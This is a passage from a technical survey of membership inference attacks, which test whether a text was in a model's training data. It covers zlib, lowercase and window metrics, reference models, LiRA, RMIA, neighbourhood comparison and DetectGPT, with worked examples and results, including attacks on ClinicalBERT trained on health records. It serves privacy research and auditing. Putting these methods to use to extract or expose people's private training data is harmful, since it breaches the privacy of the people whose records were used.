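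Dividing the summed loss by the total compressed size removes the problem. The summed losses are 580 and 1,200 nats, and their ratios to the compressed sizes are 1.45 and 1.50, so the member ranks first. This ratio is also easier to interpret. The negative log-likelihood of a text is the length of the code that an ideal compressor would produce using the model's probabilities, so the ratio compares two compressors. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) interprets the zlib score this way, treating zlib as a second model built from the statistics of the text's own substrings. This interpretation holds only if the numerator is the log-likelihood of the whole text.

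The bias had little effect in the GPT-2 study because every sample had 256 tokens, so the average and the total gave the same ranking. It becomes serious when a tester applies the formula to documents of different lengths. Cutting them all to the same number of tokens first would largely prevent it.

The header and checksum also distort the measurement for very short texts. Those six bytes are a tenth of text A's compressed size and a quarter of text B's, so they make B look harder than it is.

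Correcting for zlib size does not always help, even when texts have equal lengths. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) gave the open model GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of texts from its training data, generated candidates for the next 50, and picked the best using various scores. Perplexity alone picked the exact continuation for 37.0% of the texts. Dividing it by the compressed size gave 37.1%, but so did multiplying, so the size contributed almost nothing. This is probably because continuations of the same opening are about equally compressible, which leaves little difference in difficulty to correct.

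### Lowercasing and the 50-token window

The lowercase metric is the perplexity of the original text divided by the perplexity of the same text in lowercase. This ratio equals $\exp(L(x) - L(x'))$, where $x'$ is the lowercased text, and computing it requires no second model or compressor. If the model has memorised an exact string, lowercasing that string should make it much harder to predict.

If lowercasing raises text A's loss from 1.6 to 2.2 and text B's from 0.8 to 0.9, the ratios of original to lowercased perplexity are 0.55 and 0.90, and A is correctly ranked as more member-like. But a headline with every word capitalised, or an error log full of upper-case codes, may become harder to predict when lowercased even if the model has never seen it. If an unseen headline's loss rose from 3.0 to 3.8, its ratio would be 0.45, lower than A's. A text with no capitals always scores exactly 1,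 whether or not it was in the training data.

*Concerned with Data Contamination?* also describes a variant that uses only the perplexity of the lowercased text. Because this variant doesn't compare that perplexity with the original text's, it doesn't correct for differences in text difficulty. Later work adopted the comparison with an altered copy, but changed words instead of capitalization.

The window metric addresses a different weakness of the average, which can hide a short memorised passage inside text that the model made up. Suppose that 50 consecutive tokens of a 256-token sample are memorised, with an average loss of 0.2, and that the other 206 have an average loss of 3.5. The overall average is 2.86, so the sample seems less likely to contain memorised text than an ordinary sample with an average of 2.5. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed the perplexity of every run of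 50 consecutive tokens and kept the lowest, which here corresponds to a loss of 0.2.

The lowest perplexity over any 50-token window does not account for how predictable the text is, so 50 tokens of "I love you" would still score as a member. The metric nevertheless found 119 memorised samples, against 51 for whole-text perplexity. The marking rule favoured it, because a sample counted as memorised if any non-trivial part of it matched a web page. When applied to given documents, the metric is also biased by length. A text of 256 tokens has 207 windows and one of 1,000 tokens has 951, so the longer text is more likely to contain a window with low perplexity.

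### Smaller models and rare text

The remaining two metrics compare the largest GPT-2 with two smaller versions, Small (124 million parameters) and Medium (334 million). All three were trained on the same data, so neither smaller model is a reference that has not seen the text. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that the smaller models would have less capacity to memorise rare text while still predicting easy text well.

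"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" tested how model size affects memorisation, using a web page that listed Reddit links, some of them many times. Each model was given the beginning that these links share, and 10,000 continuations were sampled. The largest model produced every link that occurred at least 33 times on the page, Medium produced about half of them, and Small produced none. With a longer prompt and a more thorough search, Small produced only one, which occurred 359 times. Small had memorised less of the same text than Medium, which may be why it was the better comparison model for finding memorised text in all three sets of samples.

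The choice of metric also affected what kind of text Carlini and colleagues found. The table shows five of the categories they used to sort these texts. A text could belong to several categories.

| Metric | Memorised samples | News | Licences and terms | Logs and errors | URLs | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51 | under 5 | 11 | 7 | 6 | under 5 |
| Window | 119 | 21 | 16 | 10 | 11 | 8 |
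| zlib | 172 | 40 | 31 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Lowercase | 135 | 39 | 10 | 29 | under 5 | 9 |
| Small | 141 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 |
| Medium | 116 | 13 | 8 | 14 | 17 | 10 |

Lowercasing favoured headlines and logs, as expected of a method that depends on capitals. zlib found the most text overall, but much of it was common. GPT-2 easily predicts a licence that appears on thousands of websites, while zlib compresses it about as well as ordinary English, so the licence gets a very low score.

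More surprisingly, zlib found only one random string, such as an identifier or a piece of encoded data, even though such strings are the hardest to compress. This may be because the score uses total compressed size. Wallace and colleagues put the average sample at about 200 words, which might be 1,200 characters and compress to 600 bytes. Random letters and digits break into much shorter tokens. At two characters per token and six bits per character, 256 tokens would compress to only about 384 bytes. The model's loss on the random string would then have to be about a third lower than on the English text to get the same score.

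Comparing the largest GPT-2 with the Small and Medium models found 13 and 10 random strings, respectively. These matter most for privacy, because a string that occurs in a single document can identify its source. Both comparisons also found more than ten religious texts, even though such texts are common, perhaps because the largest GPT-2 can recite long passages that the smaller models lack the capacity to store. The smaller models predict most licences nearly as well as the largest one does, so the ratio is close to that for other easily predicted text.

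## Reference models as a measure of text difficulty

A second language model, called the reference model, can estimate a text's difficulty better than zlib can, because its predictions also depend on grammar, facts and familiar phrases. The comparisons with GPT-2 Small and Medium used them as reference models, although both had trained on the same text as the larger target model. Ideally, the reference model has never seen the text being tested.

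### The single-reference score

The usual score subtracts the reference's loss from the target's:

$$S(x) = L_{\text{target}}(x) - L_{\text{ref}}(x) = -\frac{1}{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The right-hand side is a per-token log-likelihood ratio with its sign flipped, so a low score suggests that the text is a member. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) calls this score R-Loss. The GPT-2 study divided the two losses instead, which gives more weight to easy texts. A 0.1 drop in loss always changes the difference by 0.1, but it changes the quotient more when the loss is 0.8 than when it is 3.0.

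For the invented texts A and B, suppose that a reference model gives losses of 2.4 and 0.7.

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Reference loss | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Score | −0.8 | +0.1 |

A typical token of A is about 2.2 times as probable under the target as under the reference, and the whole ten-token text is about 3,000 times as probable. B is slightly more probable under the reference. A threshold of −0.3 therefore flags A but not B.

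In the earlier example, the tester correctly flags A, but mostly for the wrong reason. The target would have given A a loss of 1.7 without training on it, so training explains only 0.1 of the difference between the two models' losses. The other 0.7 comes from the reference being worse than the target at predicting text like A. The tester would also flag an unseen text of the same kind, since it would score about −0.7.

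### Conditions for a good reference

A reference model should be trained on the same kind of data as the target, predict text about equally well, and not have seen the text being tested. The next table shows what happens when these conditions fail. In every row, the target has a loss of 2.4 on a member and 2.5 on a non-member. If the target had not trained on the member, its loss on that text would also have been 2.5.

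| Reference | Loss on member | Loss on non-member | Member's score | Non-member's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Equally worse on all text | 3.0 | 3.0 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Worse mainly on facts; the non-member is full of names and dates | 2.8 | 3.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Trained on little code; the non-member is code | 2.6 | 3.9 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Also trained on the member | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

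A reference model that predicts every text worse than the target by the same amount does no harm, because it shifts all the scores equally and the tester can adjust the threshold. Scores become misleading when the gap varies from text to text. Larger models usually have their biggest advantage on text that requires specific knowledge, so a weak reference makes unseen factual text look like training data. If the reference was trained on different kinds of text from the target, the score measures the target's familiarity with a genre rather than with the particular text. Both problems shrink if the tester compares only texts of the same kind.

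The last row is harder to fix. The member's score is no lower than the non-member's, because both models have memorised the member equally. If the reference had memorised it more, with a loss of 2.3, the member would score +0.1 and look less like a member than the non-member. Training the reference on the non-members instead can make an experiment's results look better than they should. The reference then gives the non-members low losses, which raises their scores and separates the groups for a reason unrelated to the target's training data.

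Whether a reference model shares training data with the target generally matters less than whether it was trained on the text being tested. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini and colleagues attacked image classifiers equally well whether or not their reference models' training sets overlapped with the target's. Training the reference models on images from a different source lowered the true positive rate at low false positive rates. The next section covers Mattern and colleagues' tests of mismatched reference models on text.

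### A test on medical notes

In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) applied the single-reference idea to ClinicalBERT, a family of models trained on about 1.2 million health records from 46,520 patients. These are masked language models, which predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides and so give no direct probability for a whole text. To score a text, the group hid a random 15% of its tokens, added up the negative log-probabilities of the hidden ones, and averaged the totals over ten random choices. They treat this figure as the text's negative log-likelihood plus an unknown constant, which is the same for every text and so doesn't affect the ranking.

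The reference model was PubMed-BERT, trained on about 4 billion words of biomedical text that did not include the records. The members were 4,072 passages from the training data, and the non-members were 4,072 passages from 89 patients whose notes were held out of training.

| | Target loss alone | PubMed-BERT as reference | General BERT as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.662 | 0.900 | 0.883 |
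| Members caught at 10% false positives | 15.6% | 79.2% | 71.5% |

Using PubMed-BERT as the reference model raised the share of members detected from 1.1% to 60.4% at a 1% false positive rate. For passages of 10 to 20 tokens, the loss alone was close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.516, and the reference model raised the AUC to 0.830. The general BERT model gave most of the same improvement, probably because every passage in the test was a medical note, so its weakness on medical language raised all its losses by a similar amount.

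These figures are much better than any in the previous sections for a model trained for a single pass over its data. Duan and colleagues point out that earlier successes with masked models involved more than ten passes over the training data.

Mireshghallah and colleagues also attacked a version of ClinicalBERT whose developers had put the patient's name at the start of every training passage. Names are hard to predict, and the members' average loss rose from 1.61 to 2.14. The AUC of the plain loss fell to 0.561, while the AUC with the reference rose to 0.960. This shows how much text difficulty can make the plain loss a worse signal, but 0.960 is probably too high. The non-members had no names added, so anyone could have separated the groups by looking for a name. Unlike the reference, the target had also learned that passages start with names, which alone would lower the members' scores.

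### Difficulty calibration with several references

A single reference also brings random error, because two models trained in the same way on different samples still disagree about individual examples. The difficulty calibration of Watson and colleagues reduces this error by averaging:

1. Collect data from the same source as the target's training data, leaving out the examples under test.
2. Train one or more reference models on it with the same procedure as the target.
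3. Compute the loss of each test example under the target and under every reference.
4. Subtract the average reference loss from the target's loss. A low result points to a member.

To choose the threshold, the researchers first tested the attack on their own data, treating half of it as members. The subtraction also works for other signals. On CIFAR-10, it raised the AUC of a signal based on the size of the loss gradient from 0.678 to 0.787.

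A cruder version of the method shows how large the random error can be. It classifies an image as a member if the target model labels it correctly and the reference model doesn't. Watson and colleagues found that this rule misclassified about 8% to 12% of non-members, even though neither model had trained on them.

Suppose that each model's loss on an unseen text varies randomly around the text's difficulty, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Subtracting the average of $K$ references leaves a spread of $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/K}$, because the target's own variation remains. If both $\sigma$ and the effect of training are 0.02 nats per token, the formula from the section on loss gives these results:

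| References | Spread of the score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 0.020 | 0.76 |

Most of the benefit of averaging over several reference models comes from the first few. Watson and colleagues measured a gain of up to 0.05 in AUC on CIFAR-10 when they used ten references instead of one. But averaging does not remove errors that all the references share. For example, if every reference predicts chemistry text less well than the target does, averaging them won't correct the difference.

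### The likelihood ratio attack

Difficulty calibration ignores how much a text's loss varies from model to model. A loss 0.1 below the average is strong evidence if models that never saw the text differ by only 0.05, and weak evidence if they differ by 0.2. Carlini and colleagues use this information in their likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. They call the reference models shadow models, because the tester trains them to imitate the target. The full version, called online, works as follows:

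1. Draw many random training sets from the same source as the target's data, and put the text under test in half of them.
2. Train a shadow model on each set.
3. Record the score that each shadow model gives the text.
4. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the text, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
5. Compute the target's score for the text. Divide its probability density under the first distribution by its density under the second. A high ratio points to a member.

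The next table applies this to four invented texts, using the loss as the score and the same standard deviation for both distributions. The last row is for the offline version, explained below.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C | Text D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss of models trained without it | 1.70 | 0.80 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| Mean loss of models trained with it | 1.60 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.68 |
| Standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
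| Target's loss | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.90 | 1.60 |
| Likelihood ratio (online) | 7.4 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance of so low a loss without training on it (offline) | 2.3% | 50% | 31% | 2.3% |

Texts A and C both have losses 0.1 below the average for models that never saw them, so difficulty calibration gives them the same score. LiRA gives much stronger evidence that A was in the training data, because the loss on C is often 0.1 below average even for models that never saw it.

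Carlini and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the score's distributions for members and non-members are known, no other test identifies more members at the same false positive rate. Suppose the score falls into one of three bands, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for a member and 10%, 30% and 60% for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 10%, a tester could flag everything in the first band and identify 60% of members, or flag a third of the middle band and identify only 10%. The best policy is to start with the band that has the highest ratio of members to non-members, as a threshold on the likelihood ratio does.

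LiRA only approximates this ideal. The lemma requires the distribution of entire trained models, which nobody can compute, so Carlini and colleagues replace each model with a single number, its score on the example, and assume that this number follows a normal distribution. The loss of image classifiers is too skewed for that assumption, so they use $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised the share of members that difficulty calibration detected at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 1.3% to 4.7%.

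The benefit of the full method depended on the data. Carlini and colleagues also attacked a small GPT-2 model that they had trained for 20 passes over half a million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. With 256 shadow models, these were the shares of members caught at 0.1% false positives:

| | CIFAR-10 images | WikiText-103 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.0% | 0.1% |
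| Difficulty calibration | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| LiRA, online | 8.4% | 1.4% |

On images, LiRA identified more than six times as many members as difficulty calibration. On text, nearly all of the improvement came from subtracting the average difficulty, and LiRA's modelling of the spread added little. LiRA's lead on text was clearer at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but it still identified only 0.09% of members, compared with 0.02% for difficulty calibration.

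### Online and offline testing

The online version requires shadow models trained on the text being tested, so each new text requires more training. If testers know a batch of texts in advance, they can use the same shadow models for the whole batch by including each text in a random half of the training sets.

The offline version of LiRA trains all its shadow models beforehand, without the texts under test. It fits only the distribution of scores from models that have not seen the text, then estimates how often such a model would produce a score at least as member-like as the target model's. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) classifies the text as a member when this probability is below the false positive rate the tester will accept.

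The offline version treats texts A and D above alike because each had a 2.3% chance of a loss this low without training. But training on D would have lowered its loss by only about 0.02, so membership explains D's low loss less well than A's. The online ratio is therefore lower for D (2.1) than for A (7.4). For image classifiers, the offline version was only modestly less accurate. On CIFAR-10, offline LiRA identified 7.1% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 8.4% for online LiRA.

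Both versions need many models. Carlini and colleagues found that accuracy improved little beyond 64 shadow models but fell quickly below that number. With fewer models, they got better results by estimating one shared standard deviation for all examples. Each of their CIFAR-10 models took only six minutes to train, so they could train hundreds.

### How RMIA manages with one or two references

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed a robust membership inference attack, RMIA, for testers with very few references. It needs only an average for each example and not a spread:

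1. Divide the target's probability for the example by the average probability under the references.
2. Compute the same ratio for many other examples from the same population.
3. Find the share of these comparison examples whose ratio the candidate's beats by a chosen factor, $\gamma$. This share is the score, and a high value points to a member.

Text A has a ratio per token of 2.2. If $\gamma$ is 1 and A's ratio is higher than the ratios of 990 of 1,000 comparison texts that the target has not seen, A's score is 0.99. A tester who flags scores of 0.99 or more can expect to flag about 1% of non-members, so the tester can use the comparison texts to set a threshold without fitting a distribution.

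Zarifzadeh and colleagues credit much of RMIA's power to these pairwise comparisons. But if every candidate is compared against the same set, with one query each, a candidate with a higher ratio never gets a lower score. The comparisons therefore can't change the ranking except by creating ties. Any improvement in ranking has to come from the ratio itself, especially from a correction in its denominator.

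According to their derivation, the average should cover equal numbers of models trained with and without the example. An offline tester has only the second kind, so RMIA estimates the missing half from a straight line. If $P_{\text{out}}$ is the average probability under the available references, the estimate for the whole is

$$P(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1+a)\,P_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-a)\right]$$

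where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses by rehearsing the attack on a reference. Suppose $a$ is 0.3 and the target gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.90. If $P_{\text{out}}$ is 0.10, the ratio is 2.2 instead of 9. If $P_{\text{out}}$ is 0.80, it is 1.03 instead of 1.13. The correction thus reins in the huge ratios that hard examples can produce by chance. Removing it, by setting $a$ to 1, lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 by up to 5.5 percentage points.

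With one reference model, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.686 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.582 for the plain loss and 0.532 for offline LiRA. A second reference model raised RMIA's AUC to 0.701, and 127 raised it to 0.717. Adding reference models helped more at strict error rates. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, RMIA caught 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.2% with 127. The lead over offline LiRA is less certain than it looks, because Zarifzadeh and colleagues say LiRA's published code did much worse in their runs than the original paper reported.

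Their main tests used images and shopping records, and the correction doesn't transfer directly to text. The probability of a whole text is tiny, about one in 9 million even for the ten tokens of text A, so the constant $(1-a)/2$ is far larger than the rest of the denominator. The ratio then ranks texts by the target's probability alone, which is the loss attack without averaging over tokens. A tester would have to use a probability per token, or set $a$ to 1, which removes the correction.

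### References for a large model

Few outsiders could train even one copy of a large language model. *Gap-K%* (2026) calls reference models costly and often impractical for pre-trained language models, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that testers struggle to assemble data that matches the original training distribution. Testers therefore have to use an existing model as the reference.

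The simplest choice of reference model is a smaller model from the target's family. It usually shares the target's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, and much of its training data. It was probably trained on the text being tested too, so the tester has to assume, as in the GPT-2 study, that it memorised less than the target did. A very small model memorises the least, but it also predicts text least accurately, and the gap between its predictions and the target's varies with the text.

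Another developer's model can match the target's size, but the tester has to assume that its training data didn't include the text. Duan and colleagues doubt this assumption, because developers tend to collect whatever is available on the web, so their datasets overlap. Different tokenisers can also distort the score. Suppose both models give a text a log-likelihood of −300, but the target splits it into 100 tokens and the reference into 125. The losses are 3.0 and 2.4, so the score is +0.6 although the two probabilities are identical. Dividing both log-likelihoods by the number of characters instead avoids this.

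Duan and colleagues tried several reference models for Pythia. Most did poorly, and combining them all didn't help. The best overall was StableLM-Base-Alpha-3B-v2. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, it raised the AUC from 0.513 to 0.558 on a mixture of the Pile's sources and from 0.516 to 0.579 on Wikipedia. They chose it by comparing results on texts they knew to be in or out of the training data, which an outside investigator may not be able to do.

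The same reference model lowered the AUC on GitHub code from 0.678 to 0.559. The plain loss probably reflected a difference in difficulty between the two sets of files. Even the Pythia model with 70 million parameters reached an AUC of 0.629 on them, although Lesci and colleagues found no lasting memorisation in a model of that size. Subtracting the reference model's loss would remove most of such a difference.

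An earlier checkpoint of the target has the same tokeniser and design, and nearly the same abilities if it is recent. The tester has to assume that the text entered training after the checkpoint was saved. Anyone who knows the full training order already knows which texts are members, so in practice this assumption would have to rest on other evidence, such as the text's publication date. Later training also improves some kinds of text more than others. Suppose that after the checkpoint, the loss fell by 0.05 on unseen web pages and by 0.15 on unseen code. A web page whose loss fell by a further 0.02 because it was in the training data would score −0.07, while unseen code would score −0.15 and look more like a member.

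Watson and colleagues propose training the target model further on other data from the same source, so that it partly forgets its original examples, and using the result as the reference. On CIFAR-10, this reached an AUC of 0.708 and kept a little over half of the gain from a reference trained from scratch. The method requires the target's weights and fresh data from the same source. It also assumes that the extra training removes the effect of having trained on the text without changing how well the model predicts similar text. Watson and colleagues tested this only on images and tabular data.

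## Neighbourhood comparison: altered copies in place of a reference model

Mattern and colleagues replace the reference model with altered copies of the text being tested, called neighbours. Each neighbour differs from the original by one word, and the tester measures the target model's loss on the original and on each neighbour. If the original has a much lower loss than its neighbours, the tester concludes that the model trained on it. The tester still needs a second model to generate the neighbours, but that model doesn't have to match the target's abilities or training data.

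### Making and scoring the neighbours

BERT, the masked model from the previous section, supplies the new words. The obvious method is to hide a word and let BERT fill the gap, but this discards the word's meaning. In "The movie was great", BERT might replace "great" with "bad". Mattern and colleagues therefore blur the word instead of hiding it:

1. Leave the word in place, but apply dropout of 0.7 to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside BERT. This sets a random 70% or so of those numbers to zero.
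2. Read off the probability that BERT gives to every other word in that position.
3. Divide each of these by one minus the probability of the original word. The result is the swap's suitability.
4. Repeat for every position in the text and keep the 100 most suitable swaps, each of which makes one neighbour.
5. Run the original and its neighbours through the target model, and subtract the neighbours' average loss from the original's.

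The division in step 3 stops a likely original word from lowering the scores of its alternatives. Suppose BERT gives the original word "film" a probability of 0.60 and its alternative "movie" 0.30, and in another position gives the original word "great" 0.10 and its alternative "good" 0.30. The suitability of "movie" is 0.30/(1 − 0.60) = 0.75, and that of "good" is 0.30/(1 − 0.10) = 0.33. "Movie" ranks higher because it has most of the probability not assigned to "film".

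With $n$ neighbours $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$, the score is

$$S(x) = L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

and a low score suggests a member. For the invented texts A and B:

| | Text A (member) | Text B (non-member) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Average loss of neighbours | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| Score | −0.7 | −0.05 |

The ranking is right, but the figure for B assumes that the new words fit its pattern almost as well as the old ones, which may not be true of real repetitive text. If each swap broke the pattern and added 5 nats to the ten-token total, the neighbours would average 1.3 and B would score −0.5.

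### Are the neighbours as likely as the original?

The method assumes that a model trained on neither the original nor the altered copy would assign both the same likelihood. Mattern and colleagues argue that the two versions are interchangeable if the change is minimal and preserves meaning and grammar. They avoided paraphrasing models because a paraphrase can also change the sentence structure.

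Text A shows what happens when the assumption fails. Without training on A, the target would have given it a loss of 1.7, as in the earlier examples. If its neighbours would still have averaged 2.3, then training on A accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.7 difference, and an unseen text of the same kind would score −0.6.

Such a penalty is likely because authors choose words for reasons that BERT can only partly recover from the context. They name a city because the event happened there, or repeat a technical term because they defined it earlier. Any competent model can therefore assign a lower probability to a replacement than to the original, even when the replacement is grammatical. But BERT also favours common words, and replacing an author's unusual adjective with an ordinary one may lower the loss.

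As with a weak reference model, the comparison can mislead because the drop in likelihood from swapping words varies between texts. The drop is larger for a sentence full of names and dates than for a loosely worded one, so the first sentence looks more like training data even if the model has seen neither.

An experiment by Duan and colleagues indicates the size of the penalty. They made neighbours of member texts by replacing 5% of the tokens, then applied a loss threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary non-members. The threshold flagged only 0.8% of the neighbours of arXiv papers and 0.5% of the neighbours of Wikipedia articles, so the altered copies tended to have higher loss than unseen human-written text. When Duan and colleagues subtracted a reference model's loss, the shares rose to 1.9% and 3.0%. The swapped words also raised the reference model's loss, so much of the penalty can't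 come from the target's training.

Under the normal model from the section on loss, the first two shares imply that the swaps raised the loss by 0.8 to 0.9 times the spread between texts. Banaei and colleagues found that inserting a text once into the training data lowered its loss by only about 0.07 times the spread. These figures come from different models and texts, and swapping 5% of the words in a 200-word text means about ten swaps, whereas Mattern and colleagues make one. But even a tenth of the increase from the swaps would be as large as the effect of training.

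### How close a neighbour should be

Changing only one word removes much of the variation in difficulty between texts. The target model predicts each token only from earlier ones, so the tokens before the swap have the same probability in both versions and cancel out. The score depends only on the swapped word and its effect on the words that follow.

The same cancellation removes part of the evidence. Suppose training lowered the loss of a 200-token text by 4 nats, spread evenly, and a swap falls halfway through. The 2-nat reduction in the first half cancels out. Much of the reduction in the second half probably cancels too, because the neighbour still has most of the words that the model learned.

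Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, studied this trade-off on images. They used the offline version of LiRA, but took the mean and spread from the target model's scores on neighbouring images instead of from shadow models. When an image generator altered a member only slightly, the copies scored much like the member. Stronger alterations gave scores closer to those the member would get from models that had never seen it. The best distance varied from one image to another, and they found no reliable way to judge neighbour quality in advance.

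Rita and colleagues' best version caught 85.0% of members on CIFAR-10 at a 0.1% false positive rate, compared with 97.0% for LiRA with real shadow models. The test made detection easier because the group had mislabelled the images under test so that the models would memorise them. Their best version also scored the neighbours with an early checkpoint of the target, from before it had memorised much, and an outsider rarely has such a checkpoint. They left language models to future work.

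When each neighbour has only one swap, scores also depend on text length. A swap that raises the total loss by 3 nats raises the average loss per token by 0.15 in a text of 20 tokens and by 0.015 in a text of 200. Short texts therefore tend to have more extreme scores, and a single threshold will flag more of them.

### The original experiment

Mattern and colleagues tested the attack on the smallest GPT-2 after fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. They did this separately with 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets and 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts, and used an equal number of other texts from each collection as non-members.

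The experiments compared the neighbour method with the plain loss and with three kinds of reference model. The base reference was GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The candidate references were copies of GPT-2 fine-tuned on similar text from elsewhere, as a realistic tester might do. The oracle reference was a copy fine-tuned on other texts from the same collection. The table shows the share of members caught at a 1% false positive rate, and each column uses the better of two candidate references.

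| Method | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 3.50% | 2.08% | 1.06% |
| Base reference | 4.24% | 5.66% | 1.21% |
| Candidate reference | 4.91% | 6.61% | not tested |
| Neighbours | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| Oracle reference | 18.90% | 13.90% | 11.70% |

On all three datasets, neighbourhood comparison identified more than twice as many members as the loss did, and it beat every reference model that a tester could realistically have had. Its lead over those models is smaller in AUC. On news, it scored 0.79 and the base reference 0.76, but on tweets one candidate reference scored higher, 0.81 to 0.77.

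Mattern and colleagues' attack is competitive with the oracle reference, as they claim, but only at the strictest error rates. At a 0.01% false positive rate on news, the neighbourhood attack identified 0.29% of members and the oracle attack 0.16%. That rate allows only six false positives among the 60,000 non-members, so a few unusual texts could reverse the order. At 1%, the oracle attack identified more than twice as many members on news and five times as many on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning had therefore left a detectable signal in the model's losses on Wikipedia text, most of which the neighbourhood attack failed to detect.

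A further test suggests that the signal found by comparing neighbours came from training. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the news data again with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single text. With $\epsilon$ at 5, the attack caught 1.29% of members at 1% false positives, close to the 1% expected from guessing. If the 8.29% had come from a difference in wording between the two halves of the dataset, most of it should have remained under differential privacy.

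They also varied the number of neighbours. These are the shares of members caught at the same 1% rate:

| Neighbours | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2.98% | 4.57% | 6.65% | 8.19% | 8.29% |
| Tweets | 3.93% | 4.88% | 6.21% | 6.63% | 7.35% |
| Wikipedia | 1.57% | 1.81% | 2.02% | 2.17% | 2.32% |

With five neighbours, the attack did worse on news than the plain loss because the average still depended heavily on which words BERT had swapped. Replacing two words per neighbour instead of one cut the news figure from 8.29% to 4.09%. This fits the idea that the swap penalty varies between texts, since more swaps add more variation.

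All of these results come from a small model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset. The attack has done little better than guessing on pre-trained models. Duan and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.511 when they tested it on the largest Pythia model.

### What a mismatched reference costs

The news results isolate the effect of the reference's training data, because the candidate and oracle references started from the same model and were each trained on 60,000 texts. One candidate's texts came from the same news collection as the oracle's, but from categories such as health and entertainment instead of world news, sport, business and science. The attack identified at most 4.91% of members with either candidate, compared with 18.90% with the oracle and 4.24% with GPT-2 without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the reference on similar news therefore helped very little. The results on tweets are harder to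 interpret, because the candidates were trained on at most 25,000 tweets and the oracle on 150,000.

The perplexities help explain why the base reference did so badly. Fine-tuning cut GPT-2's perplexity on unseen news from 56.8 to 30.0, a fall in loss of 0.64 nats per token. A typical non-member would therefore score about −0.64 against the base reference because the target had become better at predicting this kind of news. The size of that gain varies from article to article.

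Training the reference model on the right data wasn't enough either. Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned reference models on the oracle data for different lengths of time and compared their perplexities with the target's. The reference attack worked best when the two perplexities were about equal, and it beat the neighbourhood attack only when the reference model was almost as good as the target. For each reference model, the researchers also chose the training stage that detected the most members, so the table probably overstates how well the reference attacks perform.

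Later work got much better results with the base model as the reference by changing how it is compared with the target. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at tokens where the target's top prediction is wrong. They measure how much the log-probability of each correct token rose or fell relative to the base model, then divide the total increase by the total decrease. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the training data.

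Averaged over Ilić and colleagues' main tests, the ratio had an AUC of about 0.90, against 0.78 for the usual comparison of total likelihoods with the same base model. On fully fine-tuned GPT-2, it identified 39.4% of members on news and 66.3% on Wikipedia at a 1% false positive rate. These two figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 results, because Ilić and colleagues used different training sets and made every text 128 tokens long. But they show that the base reference's poor results in 2023 were partly due to averaging over all the tokens.

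### The same score as a test for machine-written text

*DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same calculation as the neighbourhood score to decide whether a language model wrote a passage. It subtracts the average log-probability of altered copies from the passage's log-probability, which differs from the neighbourhood score only in the sign and the division by length. To make the copies, it masks two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with T5, another masked model.

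DetectGPT is based on the idea that a model's output tends to lie near a local peak of its probability function, where almost any small change to the text lowers the probability. This is because the model mostly picks words to which it assigns high probability. People don't choose words by the model's probabilities, so changing their text may raise or lower the probability. On news articles written by GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, DetectGPT reached an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of its kind.

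Because of this overlap, a passage generated by the target model can score like a strong member even though it was never in the training data. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* cites a 2025 finding by Naseh and Mireshghallah that current membership attacks often mistake machine-generated non-members for members.

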